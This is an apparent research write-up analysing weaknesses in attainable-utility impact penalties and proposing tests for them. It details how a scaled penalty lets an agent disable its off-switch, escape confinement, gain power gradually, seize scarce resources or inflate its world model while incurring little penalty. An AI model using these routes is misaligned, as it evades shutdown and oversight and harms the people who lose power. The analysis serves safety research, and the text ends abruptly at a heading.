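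Once the switch is disabled, the agent can reach the goal and earn 1 − λ. At the default λ this is 0.33, far more than the tiny penalty for disabling the switch. If λ is above 1, the agent leaves the switch alone, but only because the goal is no longer worth reaching. The penalty for disabling the switch is still tiny, so an agent with another reason to stay on, such as a reward it could collect without ending the episode, might still disable it.

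The planning agent instead compares acting and then waiting until the ninth time step with waiting throughout. If the agent disables the switch and then waits, it is still on at the end and can pursue all its auxiliary goals. If it only waits, it shuts down after two steps and can pursue none of them. The difference roughly equals the whole scale, so disabling the switch incurs a penalty of about λ, and finishing the level incurs about λ again. The plan is worth roughly 1 − 2λ, which is −0.34 at the default setting, so the agent accepts shutdown.

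Here only the raw penalty uses the longer comparison, and the scale still comes from waiting a single step. If the scale came from waiting nine steps, it would be zero, because the waiting agent is off by then. A designer who lengthens the comparison in the numerator therefore can't simply lengthen it in the denominator too.

Turner and colleagues found that the length of the comparison made no difference as long as it gave the relevant events time to happen. For the off-switch, this means the comparison has to extend past the shutdown. If the designers planned to switch the agent off at step 12, a nine-step comparison would end too early to include the shutdown, and disabling the switch early would again look almost harmless.

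Assuming that the agent does nothing after each action also causes problems. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent may need several actions in a row to do something safely. If it jumps, the comparison assumes that it then does nothing to prepare for landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a crash that the agent would have avoided. They suggest assuming instead that the agent follows its current policy after the first action.

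They also note that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car on a highway, letting go of the controls will probably cause a crash. If one turn of the wheel would keep the car safe until the end of the comparison, the agent can do far more after steering than after waiting, so ordinary steering has a large penalty. If the car needs constant steering, both futures end in a crash, and the penalty is close to zero whether the move is careful or careless. Overman and Bayati allow the designer to choose a different baseline, such as the action that does least harm by some known measure. The no-op scale would then become the agent's total attainable utility after that action.

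### The scale barely changes in these worlds

The gridworlds are poor tests of a denominator that depends on the agent's power, because that power hardly varies in them. At a discount factor of 0.996, being one step farther from a rewarding state reduces its value by only 0.4%, and most states are a few steps apart. In the vase room, the scale is about 747 in all four cells the robot occupies on its way around the vase, so dividing by a fixed 747 would lead to the same route. The scale changes much only if the robot breaks the vase, which lowers it to about 497.

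Turner and colleagues described other limits of these tests in 2020, when they moved to larger worlds. The gridworlds have dozens of states, deterministic rules and one immediate side effect per level. The agent cannot pick up a tool, earn money or build a machine that would make it several times as capable, so the experiments never test an agent that becomes ten times as powerful and then breaks the same crate. Correction does test a large gain in power, but only relative to being switched off.

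## Testing how the penalty changes as the agent gains power

The 2019 gridworlds leave open what happens to the penalty when an agent becomes ten times as capable, because the scale hardly moves in them. A little algebra answers most of the question. Let B be the agent's total attainable utility after doing nothing, which is the no-op scale, and let Δ be the raw penalty of some action. The action costs the agent λΔ/B. Suppose it also brings r more task reward than waiting would. The agent then takes it whenever r is greater than λΔ/B, which is the same as

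Δ < rB/λ.

With r and λ fixed, the largest change the agent accepts grows in proportion to B. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent will take an action worth 0.1 if it changes attainable utility by less than about 15% of what the agent could already achieve. That limit is about 1.5 when B is 10, 15 when B is 100, and 149 when B is 1,000.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the penalty in a way that can be pictured geometrically, with the agent's attainable utilities as the coordinates of a point. The raw penalty is how far an action moves the point, and the scale is how far the point already lies from zero. Dividing by the scale means that a move of fixed length is penalized less the farther the point is from zero.

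Turner acknowledged in 2020 that "the denominator currently decreases the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful", and proposed a replacement based on how much more acting helps the agent's own task than doing nothing does.

If anything, the formula makes the method look better than it is, because r may grow as well. A more capable agent can often get more task reward from a single action. If r and B both rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 and from 10 to 100, the limit rises a hundredfold, from 1.5 to 149. That is more than the agent has to lose, so it would accept any loss.

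### The off-switch at three discount factors

The off-switch example, in which the robot's only auxiliary goal is to stay on, shows the same shrinkage without any change in the robot. Turner and colleagues value disabling the switch immediately at 1/(1−γ) and waiting one step at γ/(1−γ). The difference is 1 at any γ. Dividing it by the scale, which is the value of waiting, gives a scaled penalty of (1−γ)/γ, which shrinks as γ approaches 1.

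| γ | Scale | Scaled penalty for disabling | λ needed to outweigh a task gain of 0.1 | Scaled penalty if the comparison is with actual shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 1.01 |
| 0.996 | 249 | 0.004 | 24.9 | 1.004 |

(The value for waiting assumes that the first step earns nothing. Since the robot is still on during that step, it arguably should earn 1, and then the penalty for disabling the switch would be zero at every γ. A penalty of 1 is the generous figure.)

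In a task that gives a reward of 1 and then ends, the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. So at γ = 0.9, a narrow range of λ might both protect the switch and let the agent finish, but no λ does both at 0.99 or 0.996.

The last column hardly changes because being off is permanent, so the loss from it grows with the horizon about as fast as the scale does. A delay of one step has a fixed size, so it shrinks relative to the scale as the scale grows. Ordinary movement incurs little penalty at a high γ for the same reason, so a designer who raises γ to let the robot move freely also lowers the penalty for disabling the off-switch.

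### Three reasons the scale can grow

B can grow for three quite different reasons, and only one of them involves the agent getting hold of anything.

B already includes any resources the agent expects, so new resources make it jump only if they are unexpected. For example, if a supplier delivered a machine that the floor-polishing robot did not expect, the robot's attainable utility would jump from 1 to 10.

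Better planning or better estimates can change B, because the agent computes B from its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this model changes as the agent learns, and that hardly anyone has studied how this affects impact measures. For example, suppose a Q-learning agent has an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 on every step, with γ at 0.996 and a table of Q-values that starts at zero. If each round of learning updates every entry once and replaces the old value completely, the estimate of B is about 10 after 10 rounds, 83 after 100 and 216 after 500, and it approaches 250. Even though the world stays the same, the scaled penalty for a change that the agent correctly estimates at 1 falls from 0.10 to 0.012 and then to 0.005.

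An agent that mistakenly overrates its abilities tenfold also gets a tenth of the proper penalty for any fixed change. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent may have an incentive to tamper with its world model so that its actions register as low-impact. Inflating B would be one way to do this.

The designer can lengthen the agent's horizon by raising γ, without changing the agent's abilities. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 on every step, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.996 raises B from 10 to 250.

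Only more resources and better planning make the agent more dangerous. A longer horizon can make it more patient, which is a different concern, but the penalty formula doesn't distinguish among the three.

### One leap or many small steps

The no-op scale also makes the penalty smaller for gradual gains than for sudden ones, as the earlier example of ten machines showed. In general, the penalty for gradual gains is logarithmic.

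Suppose an agent raises B from 10 to 100. In one leap, the raw penalty is 90 and the scale is 10, so the cost is 9λ. If the agent gets there in several steps, each multiplying B by the same factor, every step after the first has a larger scale beneath it. Two steps cost 4.3λ in total, ten cost 2.6λ, and a hundred cost 2.33λ. In the limit, each tiny increase dB costs λ·dB/B, and these add up to

λ · ln(100/10) ≈ 2.3λ.

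Doubling B gradually adds a total penalty of about 0.7λ, whether B starts at 10 or ten million. Increasing B a thousandfold adds a penalty of 999λ if it happens in one step, but 6.9λ if it happens in many small steps. At the default λ, 6.9λ is about 4.6, which a task with a reward of 1 per step can offset in five steps.

This arithmetic ignores discounting and assumes that the agent's estimates at each step leave out the later steps. The assumption fits an agent whose opportunities appear one at a time, or one whose auxiliary estimates lag behind its planning. The planning agents in the 2019 experiments were roughly like this, since most of them took their auxiliary Q-values from a separate learner. The assumption does not fit an agent with perfect foresight, but such an agent is hardly more reassuring, because its B includes the coming gains from the start. If it can reach those gains soon,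 its B is already near 100, and it gets the lower penalties before it has acquired anything.

### Gaining power as an investment

Once B has risen from 10 to 100, the penalty for a side effect of size 1 is 0.01λ instead of 0.1λ, a reduction of 0.09λ. The penalty for the leap was 9λ, so these reductions offset it after 100 such side effects. If the agent took the small steps instead, they offset the total penalty for those steps after only 26.

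The break-even number for a leap is the new B divided by the size of each side effect, here 100/1. If each side effect has a size of 5, the leap breaks even after 20 side effects. So the agents whose work does the most damage gain the most from a leap. Raising λ doesn't change the break-even number, because it multiplies the penalty for the leap and the later reductions in penalty equally. A very high λ can still stop the agent from leaping or causing the side effects, but only by making the whole job not worth doing.

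The leap pays off only if the discount factor γ is high enough. If the agent causes one side effect per step forever after the leap, the savings are worth 0.09λ·γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 8.9λ, just short of the 9λ the leap costs. At γ = 0.996 it is 22.4λ. Small steps in quick succession pay off once γ is above about 0.96.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a threshold of the same kind in a different setting. In the model, an AI can only give advice, and a person follows a certain fraction of it. Some messages make the person more reliant, which raises that fraction. If the AI is rewarded for the person's approval in each round, building reliance increases its total reward only if there are enough rounds left. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

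A test can miss such an incentive if its episodes are too short. Episodes in the 2019 gridworlds lasted at most 20 steps. With one side effect of size 1 per step, neither the leap nor the small steps would have produced a net benefit for the agent in that time, even if the agent could have gained power there.

Smaller penalties for side effects it would cause anyway are only part of the agent's incentive to gain power. Suppose each side effect comes with 0.05 of task reward, and λ is 0.67. At B = 10 the penalty is 0.067, so the agent avoids the side effect. At B = 100 the penalty is 0.0067, so the agent causes it for a net gain of 0.043. More power therefore makes actions worthwhile that the penalty used to rule out. Power also usually helps with the task directly, which is why people worried about agents seeking it in the first place.

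### The case for a relative measure

Dividing the penalty by B is right when the effects of normal work grow in proportion to the agent's power. Consider a program that assigns work in a warehouse. With a few forklifts, B is 10 and a routine reassignment changes attainable utility by 0.5. With a hundred times the equipment, B is 1,000 and a routine reassignment changes it by 50. Dividing by B gives a scaled penalty of 0.05 in both warehouses. Dividing by a fixed 10 gives 0.05 in the small warehouse and 5 in the large one. At the default λ, every routine decision in the large warehouse would then have to earn more than 3.35 in task reward to be worth making, and work there would stop.

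The scale also keeps λ comparable from one task to the next. For example, the threshold of 1 for finishing a gridworld held whatever auxiliary goals the agent drew. This helps most when someone has to choose λ in advance and keep it fixed. Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the system is running, so they drop the scale from their version.

Normalization also has a more principled justification. Dividing a small change in one goal's attainable utility by the current value gives the change in its logarithm, and logarithms are a natural way to measure power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a logarithmic measure of people's power. The measure scores how well a person can attain each possible goal on a scale from 0 to 1, raises each score to an exponent greater than 1 (so that reliable options count for more than long shots), adds up the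 results and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power.

The logarithm follows from requiring that power in two unrelated situations add up. Four options (2 bits) in one situation and eight (3 bits) in another make 32 combinations (5 bits). Losing half of one's options always reduces power by one bit, however many there were.

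But the denominator here is based on the options of the person who suffers the loss. Someone with four options who loses two of them loses a full bit, while someone with 1,024 options who loses two loses about 0.003 bits. The AI's power doesn't affect either figure. Heitzig and Potham also give more weight to people with little power when they combine several people's scores. This form of relative measurement therefore protects people with little power, unlike the no-op scale, which is more lenient toward powerful agents.

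### Losses to other people

AUP divides by the agent's own power because it measures impact from the agent's position. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. If an agent cuts the electricity to a clinic for a day, the patients lose a day of treatment whether the agent controls one generator or a national grid. But the scaled penalty could be a thousand times smaller for the agent that controls the grid.

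Oberman's measure of loss, by contrast, has a fixed unit: the AI's influence can make the loss larger but never changes the unit. The measure takes what a person could have attained with no AI present, judged by that person's original goals, and subtracts what the person can expect to attain in the relationship as it actually unfolds. If someone could have attained 10 without the AI and can expect 9 with it, the loss is 1.

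Power can also shrink the raw penalty, before any division. Naiff and Goel observe that a sufficiently powerful agent can do something drastic and still keep its goals attainable, because it has so many other actions available. They raise this against measures based on which states an agent can reach, but it also applies to attainable utility. A delivery robot that wrecks a bridge loses access to everything on the far side, while an agent with a fleet of aircraft loses almost nothing. Suppose the raw penalty falls from 1 to 0.1 while the denominator B rises from 10 to 100. The scaled penalty then falls from 0.1 to 0.001, a hundredfold drop, and only a factor of ten comes from the denominator. No denominator based on the agent's power alone can correct for both factors unless it shrinks as the agent grows stronger, which would freeze the warehouse again.

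The older approach measures impact on an absolute scale. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein give the AI a utility of u − μR, where u is the value of its task, R is its impact and μ is a fixed weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R. If u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the AI never gains by accepting an R above 1/μ, however capable it becomes. Under the no-op scale, the limit on a change is rB/λ, which rises as the agent gains power. But the absolute approach requires someone to define R and choose its units, and the difficulty of doing so is what led to scaling the penalty.

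*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids part of that difficulty by using auxiliary utilities that stay between 0 and 1. In its single-round version, these utilities describe the state of the world after the round and don't sum over future steps, so a longer horizon can't dilute them. An action that lowers one of ten such utilities from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged gets a penalty of 0.05, regardless of what else the agent can do.

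### Running the test

Before using any denominator on a capable agent, a designer can check it for this kind of shrinkage by holding the side effect fixed and varying the agent's power.

1. Choose a side effect that its victims would describe in the same words whoever caused it, such as one broken vase. Add a temporary one, such as taking the vase away for a single step.
2. Build versions of the world that differ only in the agent's resources. The extra resources should have nothing to do with the vase. The poorer agent should also have no way of getting them, or its attainable utility will already include them.
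3. In each version, solve for the Q-values exactly at several discount factors. This keeps learning errors out of the result. A separate run can then fix the resources and γ and vary only the amount of training.
4. Record the raw penalty and the scale separately, then plot the scaled penalty against B, with logarithmic axes.

This test uses a hypothetical robot with ten auxiliary goals. One gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is whole and in its place. The other nine reward different kinds of work unrelated to the vase, giving 0.1 per step by hand and 1 per step with the right equipment.

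| | γ = 0.9, by hand | γ = 0.9, equipped | γ = 0.996, by hand | γ = 0.996, equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 19 | 100 | 475 | 2,500 |
| Raw penalty, breaking the vase | 10 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| Scaled penalty, breaking the vase | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Raw penalty, removing it for one step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled penalty, removing it for one step | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 |

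Equipment cuts both scaled penalties to about a fifth of their earlier values. The longer horizon (higher γ) leaves the penalty for breaking the vase unchanged but divides the penalty for removing it by 25. A designer who varied only γ and tested only permanent damage would not see a problem with this denominator.

The slope of the plot shows how quickly the penalty shrinks as the agent gains power. A flat line means that the side effect gets the same penalty at every level of power. A slope of −1 means that the raw penalty stays constant while the scale grows, as with the vase when the robot gets its equipment. A steeper decline means that the raw penalty is falling too, as with the bridge, so the designer has to change the auxiliary goals or the comparison as well as the denominator.

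The test needs a control because a fixed denominator would pass the equipment test perfectly. The control should be an ordinary task whose effects grow with the agent's resources, such as reassigning the forklifts. Under a fixed denominator, the penalty for this task rises as the agent gains resources, and the agent eventually stops working.

Finally, the designer can draw a horizontal line at r/λ, the scaled penalty at which an action stops being worthwhile. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.67, the line is at 0.15. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for the robot working by hand is well above the line, so it leaves the vase alone, but the penalty for the equipped robot is below the line, so it breaks the vase. The penalty crosses the line at B = 67, and it stops protecting the vase if this robot's power rises beyond that.

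## Testing whether the auxiliary goals are near their ceiling

The equipped robot in the last test has B = 100 when γ is 0.9 and B = 2,500 when γ is 0.996. These are the highest possible totals for ten goals, because a goal that gives at most 1 per step has a ceiling of 1/(1−γ). If a supplier offers the robot a second warehouse, the raw penalty for accepting is zero because the robot's auxiliary goals are already worth as much as they can be, and the scaled penalty is also zero whatever λ or denominator is chosen.

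### How much room is left for gains

Let u be the agent's attainable utility after doing nothing, as a fraction of the ceiling. The largest possible gain takes it from u to 1. Under the no-op scale, the scaled penalty for that gain is

(1 − u)/u = 1/u − 1.

| u | Largest scaled penalty for a gain | Cost at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

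An agent whose attainable utility on the auxiliary goals is already 0.99 will therefore accept any increase in its power that brings more than 0.007 in task reward. The incentive to seek power isn't capped the way the penalty is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that, for a wide range of decision-making procedures, the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

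The off-switch example is an extreme case. Turner and colleagues value waiting one step at γ/(1−γ), so u equals γ, and the tiny penalty for disabling the switch is already the largest penalty any gain can receive.

Small worlds with a high discount factor are close to the ceiling from the start. In the vase room, the scale is about 747 at γ = 0.996, and the maximum for three goals is 750. If the agent can reach a goal's best state with certainty in k steps, that goal's u is at least γ^k, so a more patient agent has less room for gains even if it has no more equipment. The next table uses a goal that gives no reward until the agent reaches its best state, 20 steps away.

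| γ | u | Largest scaled penalty for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With several goals, the average u sets the limit, and goals at their ceiling reduce the penalty for changes in the others. Suppose a designer has one demanding goal at 0.1 and nine easy ones at 0.99. If the demanding goal rises to 1, the scaled penalty is 0.9/9.01, or about 0.1. Without the easy goals, it would be 9. The easy goals add almost nothing to the numerator because they can hardly rise, but they make up nearly all of the denominator.

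### From 0.5 to 0.9, and from 0.9 to 0.99

Turner raised this problem in 2020 with the example of an agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 of the highest attainable utility. Its scaled penalty is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.09/0.9, or 0.1, though Turner thought this was a far larger increase in power. An agent might manage the first move by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but the second probably involves taking power away from people.

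A survival goal shows why this is plausible. Suppose the goal gives 1 for every step the agent is still running, γ is 0.996, and the agent has a fixed chance of being permanently stopped on each step. That chance is about 1 in 250 at u = 0.5, 1 in 2,200 at u = 0.9, and 1 in 25,000 at u = 0.99, so each of these increases in u requires cutting the risk roughly tenfold. The agent would presumably start with easy ways of reducing risk, such as backups or a better lock, and the remaining risks may include the people who can switch it off.

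This problem is separate from the growing denominator. When only the denominator grows, the raw penalty still includes the whole change, and a designer who knew how powerful the agent had become could raise λ to compensate. Here the raw changes are 0.4 and 0.09, so even a fixed denominator would leave the two moves in the wrong order. Dividing by the no-op scale widens the ratio between them from about 4:1 to 8:1.

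Since λ multiplies both penalties, it can't change their order either. Suppose the move from 0.9 to 0.99 would add 0.5 to the task reward. Preventing it requires a λ of at least 5, which penalizes the move from 0.5 to 0.9 by at least 4, so the designer has to give up most harmless improvements to stop the dangerous one.

A denominator that shrinks near the ceiling can reverse the order. For example, dividing by the remaining *headroom*, 1 − u, gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first move and 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for the second. This is an illustration, not a published proposal. Its advantage is that headroom is the difference between two values of the same goal, so dividing by it cancels both the multiplier c and the constant b, provided that rewards continue forever.

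But dividing by headroom fails badly in the vase room. At γ = 0.996 the robot has only about 3 of its 750 left to gain, all of it from being nearer the window. Stepping down has a raw penalty of about 2, so dividing by headroom gives 0.67 for one ordinary step, compared with 0.003 on the no-op scale. Breaking the vase would get about 84 when divided by headroom, and for a robot with no headroom the denominator would be zero.

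The failure also shows that Turner's example assumes other people hold what the agent still lacks. Closeness to the ceiling is a sign of danger only if that is true. In the vase room, the robot can gain the last 0.4% by walking a short way across the floor to the window, and nobody loses anything. The value of u doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Why repairable damage barely registers

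Losses have no such limit near the ceiling, since an agent at 0.99 has nearly everything to lose. They can still be tiny if the agent can undo the damage. In an appendix to their 2020 paper on the larger SafeLife worlds, Turner and colleagues prove a bound. If an agent can certainly get from one state to another within k steps, and back again within k steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between the two states by more than

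(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

After the damage, the agent can spend k steps on repairs. In the worst case, it collects no reward during those steps and then is back where it started, so it keeps at least γ^k of the original value. For a goal that gives no reward until the repair is complete, the scaled loss is therefore about 1 − γ^k.

| Steps to repair | Scaled loss at γ = 0.97 | Scaled loss at γ = 0.996 |
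|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

(The SafeLife tests used 0.97.)

This is an advantage for a weak agent. Turner and colleagues note that their agent could push crates around with little penalty because it could put them back later. A simpler agent, penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value, was more constrained and consistently earned less reward.

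But k measures how fast the agent could repair the damage, and a more capable agent repairs things faster. If it cuts the repair time for some piece of damage from 100 steps to 5, the scaled loss falls from 0.33 to 0.02. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the agent will carry out the repair. An agent that could rebuild a demolished clinic in five steps gets the small penalty even if it never rebuilds it and the patients are left without a clinic.

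Turner applied this to an extreme case, *AI boxing*, which means keeping an AI on an isolated computer with few channels to the outside world. Turner thinks boxing a superintelligence barely reduces its near-optimal attainable utility, because its best plan starts with getting out, perhaps by persuading someone to help. If getting out takes five steps, confinement lowers attainable utility by at most 2% at γ = 0.996, and the penalty for escaping is about as small. Turner asked whether such an agent's power ever changes significantly, unless someone shuts it off.

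### Harder goals and goals without a limit

One remedy is to choose auxiliary goals that the agent can't yet achieve. A single hard goal is not enough, because its penalty is enormous at first (49 for a rise from 0.01 to 0.5) and zero once the agent has mastered it. A series of increasingly hard goals works better. Suppose there are ten, each requiring more equipment than the one before and each worth either nothing or its full ceiling. Each goal that the agent becomes able to achieve then gives a raw penalty of one ceiling. The scaled penalty is 1 for going from one achievable goal to two, but 0.11 for going from nine to ten. It declines only because the denominator grows, and a designer can change the denominator. Once the agent can achieve all ten goals, further gains in power add no penalty.

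Hard goals are also hard to learn. If an agent explores at random and never reaches the rewarding state, its estimate of how well it can achieve the goal stays at zero, whether the goal is impossible or merely difficult. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried auxiliary rewards based on richer summaries of the screen, with up to 64 numbers instead of one. These were harder to learn, and the agents caused more side effects in most training settings. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one also gave surprisingly poor results. None of these goals was a ladder, so the tests don't refute that idea, but they suggest that a demanding goal is useless if the agent can't estimate how well it could achieve it.

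An auxiliary goal could have no ceiling, for example if it rewarded the agent for every paperclip it owned. Doubling the agent's attainable utility for this goal would always get a scaled penalty of 1, however rich the agent already was.

In a world with finitely many states and actions, every reward function has a maximum, so this only raises the ceiling. In a world without that limit, the discounted sum of rewards can become infinite. With a discount factor of 0.996, this happens if the reward can keep growing by more than about 0.4% per step. Attainable utility is then infinite both after acting and after waiting, so the difference between them is undefined. Even below that rate, one fast-growing goal would soon outweigh all the others in the total.

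Bounding goals also makes it possible to give one of them priority over the rest. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference to humans a weight large enough to outweigh the most that truthfulness, low impact and the task could contribute together. If the impact penalty had no limit, no fixed weight would be large enough. But the same ceiling applies here. If the chance that the off-switch works is already 0.99, the corresponding utility can rise by only 0.01.

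### Goals that depend on scarce things

A designer who worries that the agent will take things from people could choose auxiliary goals that the agent can achieve only by doing so. For example, an auxiliary goal might give a reward on each step equal to the agent's share of a region's electricity, since other people can't use whatever electricity the agent gains. The share can't exceed 1, but an ordinary agent's share is close to zero, so it has plenty of room to grow.

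This works only if taking the electricity would be slow or difficult. Attainable utility includes whatever the agent could take later, so an agent that holds 1% now but could seize the whole supply in 50 steps has a u of about 0.82 at γ = 0.996, and the largest penalty for a gain is 0.22. If seizing the supply would take 500 steps, u is about 0.14 and the largest penalty is about 6. The goal therefore becomes less sensitive to gains as people become less able to resist.

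It also requires the designer to list the scarce things that matter, and random auxiliary goals were appealing partly because they avoided this. Electricity, land and money are easy to think of, but public attention or the trust of officials might be as useful to a capable agent and are much harder to write into a reward function.

### Transforming ability before adding it up

Another approach is to change the units so that an increase near the ceiling counts for more. Heitzig and Potham (2025) do something similar in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In their logarithmic measure of people's power, they raise a person's probability of achieving each goal to an exponent ζ before adding the results across goals.

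The experiments use ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives 1 + 1 = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. An AI that maximizes the measure therefore has a reason to reduce people's uncertainty. As a side effect, squaring stretches the scale near 1 and compresses it near 0.

Applied to Turner's two moves, with a single goal, the different measures give these changes:

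| Measure | From 0.5 to 0.9 | From 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Change divided by starting level | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Change divided by headroom | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Change in the square | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Change in the logarithm of the square, in bits | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Change in log odds, ln(u/(1−u)) | 2.20 | 2.40 |

Squaring helps a little, but correcting the order would take an exponent above about 7. Taking the logarithm afterwards undoes even that small improvement, because for a single goal the exponent then multiplies both changes equally. The measure also has a ceiling. Someone who can achieve each of 1,024 goals with probability 0.99 has 9.97 bits of power out of a possible 10.

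The later steps compress the top of the scale further. Before summing across people, Heitzig and Potham convert each person's power W into −2^(−ξW), with ξ = 1. Going from 1 bit to 2 then adds 0.25 to the sum, while going from 9 bits to 10 adds about 0.001. They chose ξ so that no benefit to a person who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away someone else's last choice between two options. A final exponent, slightly above 1 in the experiments, discourages trading power at one time for power at another. These steps make sense for protecting people who have little power, but they would be worse than the raw change for detecting that a powerful agent has become more powerful.

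The measure is more useful when applied to people, as intended, because the agent's own ceiling doesn't affect it. But it still misses gains by the agent that take nothing from anyone. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might inadvertently gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose findings only it can understand. Their learning experiment was also small. It used a gridworld with one person behind a locked door, and in all five runs the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

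Log odds, in the last row of the table, put Turner's moves in the right order. They match the survival example, where each move cut the risk about tenfold, and they have no upper limit. But any transformation that magnifies changes near the ceiling also magnifies errors there. If u is 0.99 but the estimate could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, the log odds could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, a range nearly half the size of either move.

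### Signs of saturation

The designer first divides each auxiliary goal's Q-value for the no-op by that goal's own ceiling and plots the results for many states. A cluster near 1 means that the goals are saturated. Each goal's ceiling is the highest reward it can give, times 1/(1−γ), and for random goals this is usually below the theoretical maximum. In a room with eleven states, for example, the best of eleven random numbers between 0 and 1 averages about 0.92. At γ = 0.996, a typical goal's ceiling is therefore about 229, and a designer who used the theoretical maximum of 250 would think that a saturated goal could still increase.

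Penalties close to the estimation error are another sign that the auxiliary goals are near their ceiling. At u = 0.99 and γ = 0.996, the headroom is 2.5. If each Q-value is accurate to within 1% of the ceiling, the difference between two of them can be wrong by 5, which is twice the largest possible gain. The designer can estimate this error by training the auxiliary Q-values several times from different random starting points and measuring how much the penalty for one action varies.

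Because the penalty adds up absolute values, errors don't cancel. Suppose there are 30 goals, and the error in each difference follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An action that changes nothing still gets an average raw penalty of about 24. Divided by a scale of about 7,400, that is 0.003, roughly a third of the largest penalty that any gain can get at u = 0.99. More training may reduce the error, but in SafeLife the auxiliary network stopped learning before the agent began to train on the penalty, so any remaining errors were permanent.

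Overman and Bayati show that when harmful actions score almost the same as the baseline, the penalty needs a very large weight to stop them. They also show that errors in the scores can shrink the margin between harmful actions and the baseline by up to twice the total error. Turner and colleagues suggest having the agent learn the difference between acting and doing nothing directly, instead of estimating two large values and subtracting. This might reduce the noise, but it can't restore a difference that the ceiling has removed.

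A small penalty could also mean that an action is harmless, so the designer needs to test actions whose effects are known to be large. In simulation, the designer can offer the agent a large, unexpected gain, such as the second warehouse, and record the raw penalty for accepting it. Repeating the offer to agents that start with less shows whether the raw penalty shrinks as u rises. For losses, the designer can compare confining the agent with shutting it off permanently. If the scaled penalty is near 1 for shutdown and near zero for confinement, the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals depends on little except whether it is on.

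## Dividing by the impact of a reference action

Near the ceiling, the raw penalty shrinks while the no-op scale stays large, but the first denominator proposed for AUP can shrink along with the raw penalty. In 2018, *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggested building a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. Sending the signal is the reference action. At every time step, the agent estimates the raw penalty it would incur by sending the signal now and uses that estimate as the unit of impact, without having to send the signal.

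### A budget measured in paperclips

The 2018 version scores whole plans. The task utility u_A gives a number between 0 and 1 to a history h, which is a sequence of actions and observations. The auxiliary goals also range from 0 to 1, and their weights add up to at most 1, so no single action can have a raw penalty above 1. For each action, the agent compares two futures. In one it follows the plan up to and including that action and then waits, and in the other it stops just before the action and waits. If the plan starts at time t and has n + 1 actions, its modified utility is

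u′_A(h_{1:t+n}) = u_A(h_{1:t+n}) − Σ_{k=0}^{n} Penalty(h_{<t+k} a_{t+k}) / (N · ImpactUnit).

ImpactUnit is the raw penalty of making the paperclip, and N is a positive whole number that the designer chooses. In the notation of the later formula, ImpactUnit is the scale and 1/N is λ. N limits how much impact the agent will accept, because a plan can earn at most 1 and doing nothing never scores below 0. If a plan's raw penalties add up to more than N times ImpactUnit, its score is negative and the agent does better by doing nothing.

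Without a further rule, the agent would get a new budget every time it made a new plan. Suppose pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and the agent expects to earn 0.5 by pressing it. The agent never plans more than five presses, but if the button keeps failing, the agent makes a new plan after each press and ignores the penalties for earlier presses. The post therefore subtracts past penalties from the score of every plan that includes any action. A plan that only waits is still scored with the plain u_A. The record of past penalties resets only at the end of a long period, such as 100 years.

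In one of the post's examples, whether the agent accepts shutdown depends on the size of the budget, N. The agent believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off, and it has three auxiliary goals that it could fully achieve if it stayed on. Disabling the switch has a raw penalty of 0.95. With an assumed unit of 0.5 and N = 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent can't earn more than 1, so it accepts shutdown. With N = 4, the scaled penalty would be 0.475, and an agent that could earn 1 by staying on would disable the switch. But a unit of 0.5 is far larger than the impact of any real paperclip. If the unit were 0.001, the raw penalty for disabling the switch would equal the impact of 950 paperclips, and any budget below 950 would keep the agent from disabling it.

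### Why the unit can keep up with the agent

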